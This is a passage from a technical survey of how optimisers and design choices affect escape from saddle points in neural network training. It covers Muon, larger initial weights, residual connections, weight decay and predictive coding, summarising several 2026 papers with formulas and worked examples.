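*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies networks with two weight matrices, where the saddle at zero is strict. Under Muon, once the singular directions have lined up, each singular value of each matrix grows by η per step. A component of strength s is then complete after about √s/η steps, so the weakest components finish first, whereas under gradient descent they finish last. The evidence is calculations and simulations, not a rigorous proof. With L aligned layers of equal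 size, the same rule would give about s^(1/L)/η steps, so the power-law wait at a non-strict saddle would also disappear.

Steps of constant length make the singular values oscillate around their targets forever. Halving the length at each step near the targets restores convergence. Large steps can also trap the weights around the origin. In the two-weight network, weights that start at (−α, α) and take steps of length 2α jump to (α, −α) and back indefinitely. (Rhee and colleagues give the length as α, but a step of that length would land exactly on the saddle, and the weights would stop there.) Steps much smaller than the difference in size between the two weights avoid the trap, because the smaller weight then changes sign first.

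*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified Muon, with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum, on linear self-attention, whose saddle at zero is non-strict, with descent order 3. Simplified Muon learns all the attention heads at the same time, instead of one after another as gradient flow does.

Muon shortens the stall but loses the preference for simple solutions that slow, stepwise learning provides. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, showing it only two output formats for each input format. Gradient descent found the shared structure and generalised to the unseen pairs. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but memorised them separately. Gradient descent's preference for strong features is not always useful, however. When they added a misleading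 pixel to images of digits, gradient descent did better than Muon if the pixel was faint but worse if it was bright.

Small batches bring back some of the order. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show that averaging over gradient noise softens the orthogonalisation, so that larger remaining errors again produce faster growth. For L aligned layers and strong noise, a component of final strength s and current strength θ grows at a rate proportional to

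θ^(1−1/L) (s − θ)

whereas gradient flow has θ^(2−2/L) in place of θ^(1−1/L). Stronger components therefore finish earlier, but the exponent of θ is below one, so the power-law wait does not return. The derivation assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, with a variance proportional to the loss. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed step size raised the total effective rank, a measure of how many directions the weight matrices use, by only 0.6%.

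Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, derive an escape time that does not grow with the number of weights. It is of order 1/(ηλ), up to a logarithm, where −λ is the negative curvature at the saddle. They assume λ > 0, so the result covers only strict saddles, and the bound goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. They also assume that the useful part of the gradient has low rank and spreads evenly over the weights. The last phase of the escape takes few steps in large matrices partly because their version of Muon multiplies the step by the square root of the matrix dimension.

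Practical versions of Muon orthogonalise only approximately. The version that Long and colleagues analyse divides the gradient by its total norm and then applies a polynomial five times. Each application multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, so five multiply it by about 485. A component whose share of the gradient is far below 1/485 therefore still receives a small step. This hardly matters at zero weights, where all components are small together. At a later saddle, oscillations or sampling noise in the learned components could dominate the gradient and bring back the stall.

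### Larger initial weights

Under the escape law of Rawal and DeWeese, a network with six layers that start with small weights stalls for a time of order ε^(−4). Enlarging the initial weights in two of those layers shortens the stall to order ε^(−2), and enlarging them in four makes it logarithmic.

The drawback is again a weaker bias towards simple solutions, as in the matrix-completion experiment of Jacot and colleagues. Very large initial weights can also put a wide network into "lazy" training, in which its internal features hardly change.

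### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer with a single weight multiplies its input by 1 + w instead of w. For a chain of such layers with input 1 and target y, the loss is

½((1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)⋯(1 + w_L) − y)²

When all weights are zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is 1 − y. The origin is therefore not a critical point at any depth, unless the target y is 1.

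On the scalar chain, adding residual connections replaces each weight w with 1 + w, which moves the saddles to points where at least two weights equal −1. Starting the residual chain with all weights at zero is therefore equivalent to starting the original chain with all weights at 1. Training with small initial weights then begins well away from the saddles, but it can still reach them. For example, if the target is −1 and all weights start at zero, gradient flow keeps the weights equal and shrinks every factor 1 + w towards zero. It converges to the point where all weights are −1, which is a saddle of order L.

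Residual connections can also make signals grow too large. If each weight has mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the mean square of the product grows by 9% per layer, or by a factor of about 5,500 over 100 layers. Orvieto and colleagues found that gradients in deep networks stayed stable only when they combined residual connections with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, and exploded with either one alone.

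### Weight decay turns the saddle into a trap

Weight decay adds a penalty ½βΣwᵢ² to the loss, which raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by β. At the origin of the two-weight chain, the eigenvalues become β + 1 and β − 1, so the origin remains a strict saddle as long as β is below one.

With three or more layers the Hessian at the origin was zero, so it is now β times the identity matrix. The origin becomes a true local minimum for every positive β, however small. If all k weights of the chain are equal, the slope leads back to zero from any size below about

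β^(1/(k−2))

For β = 0.0001, this threshold is 0.0001 with three layers, 0.01 with four and 0.1 with six. Gradient flow started at 0.05 therefore escapes in the four-layer chain but converges to zero in the six-layer chain.

AdamW is less vulnerable because it applies the decay separately from the normalised gradient. On the scalar chain, if the gradient is large compared with κ, one step raises a small weight by about η and decay lowers it by only ηβw. If the penalty is part of the gradient that Adam normalises, the trap remains, because the penalty determines the sign of each step near zero. Switching weight decay off until the network has left the plateau also removes the trap, but the weights grow unchecked until then.

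With residual connections, the same penalty pulls each layer towards the identity and away from the saddles.

### An objective without the non-strict saddle

Predictive coding, a training method derived from a theory of how the brain works, replaces the loss with a different function of the weights. It treats the activities of the hidden layers as free variables and assigns them the energy

½ Σ ‖zₗ − Wₗzₗ₋₁‖²

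where zₗ is the activity of layer ℓ, the input fixes z₀ and the target fixes the last layer. The method first adjusts the hidden activities until the energy stops falling, and only then takes a gradient step on the weights. The weights therefore descend on the equilibrated energy, the energy that remains after the activities have settled.

Innocenti and colleagues derived this energy exactly for deep linear networks. It is the squared error, rescaled by a matrix that depends on the weights. For the three-weight chain with input and target 1, it equals

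½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)² / (1 + w₃² + w₂²w₃²)

Near the origin, the denominator changes at second order and the numerator only at third, so the energy is approximately ½ − ½w₃². The curvature along w₃ is −1, so the saddle has become strict. Increasing w₃ lowers the energy even while the network's output is still zero, because a shift in the last hidden activity can account for part of the target. As w₃ grows, the curvature along w₂ also becomes negative, reaching −¼ at w₃ = 1.

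They prove that in deep linear networks of any depth, the origin is a strict saddle of the equilibrated energy, and so are all other critical points where the last matrix and the product of the others are both zero. The proof does not cover saddles where the network has already learned some components. Training also quickly left saddles of this kind in their experiments, and they conjecture that every saddle of the equilibrated energy is strict.

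The experiments included nonlinear and convolutional networks on image classification. Starting near the non-strict saddles of the ordinary loss, stochastic gradient descent escaped much faster on the equilibrated energy than on the loss with the same step size. However, each weight update on the equilibrated energy requires an inner optimisation of the activities, so fewer updates may not mean less computation. The rescaling also flattens the minima. In the three-weight chain with all weights at 1, the denominator is 3, so the curvature is a third of its value under the ordinary loss.

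The inner optimisation gets harder in the deep networks that would benefit most. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) shows that finding the equilibrium becomes worse conditioned as training proceeds and as networks grow wider and, above all, deeper. Partly for this reason, deep predictive-coding networks had been practically untrainable. μPC, a new way of scaling the weights, allowed stable training of networks with more than 100 layers, so far on simple classification tasks. The thesis limits the landscape result to fully connected networks without residual connections.
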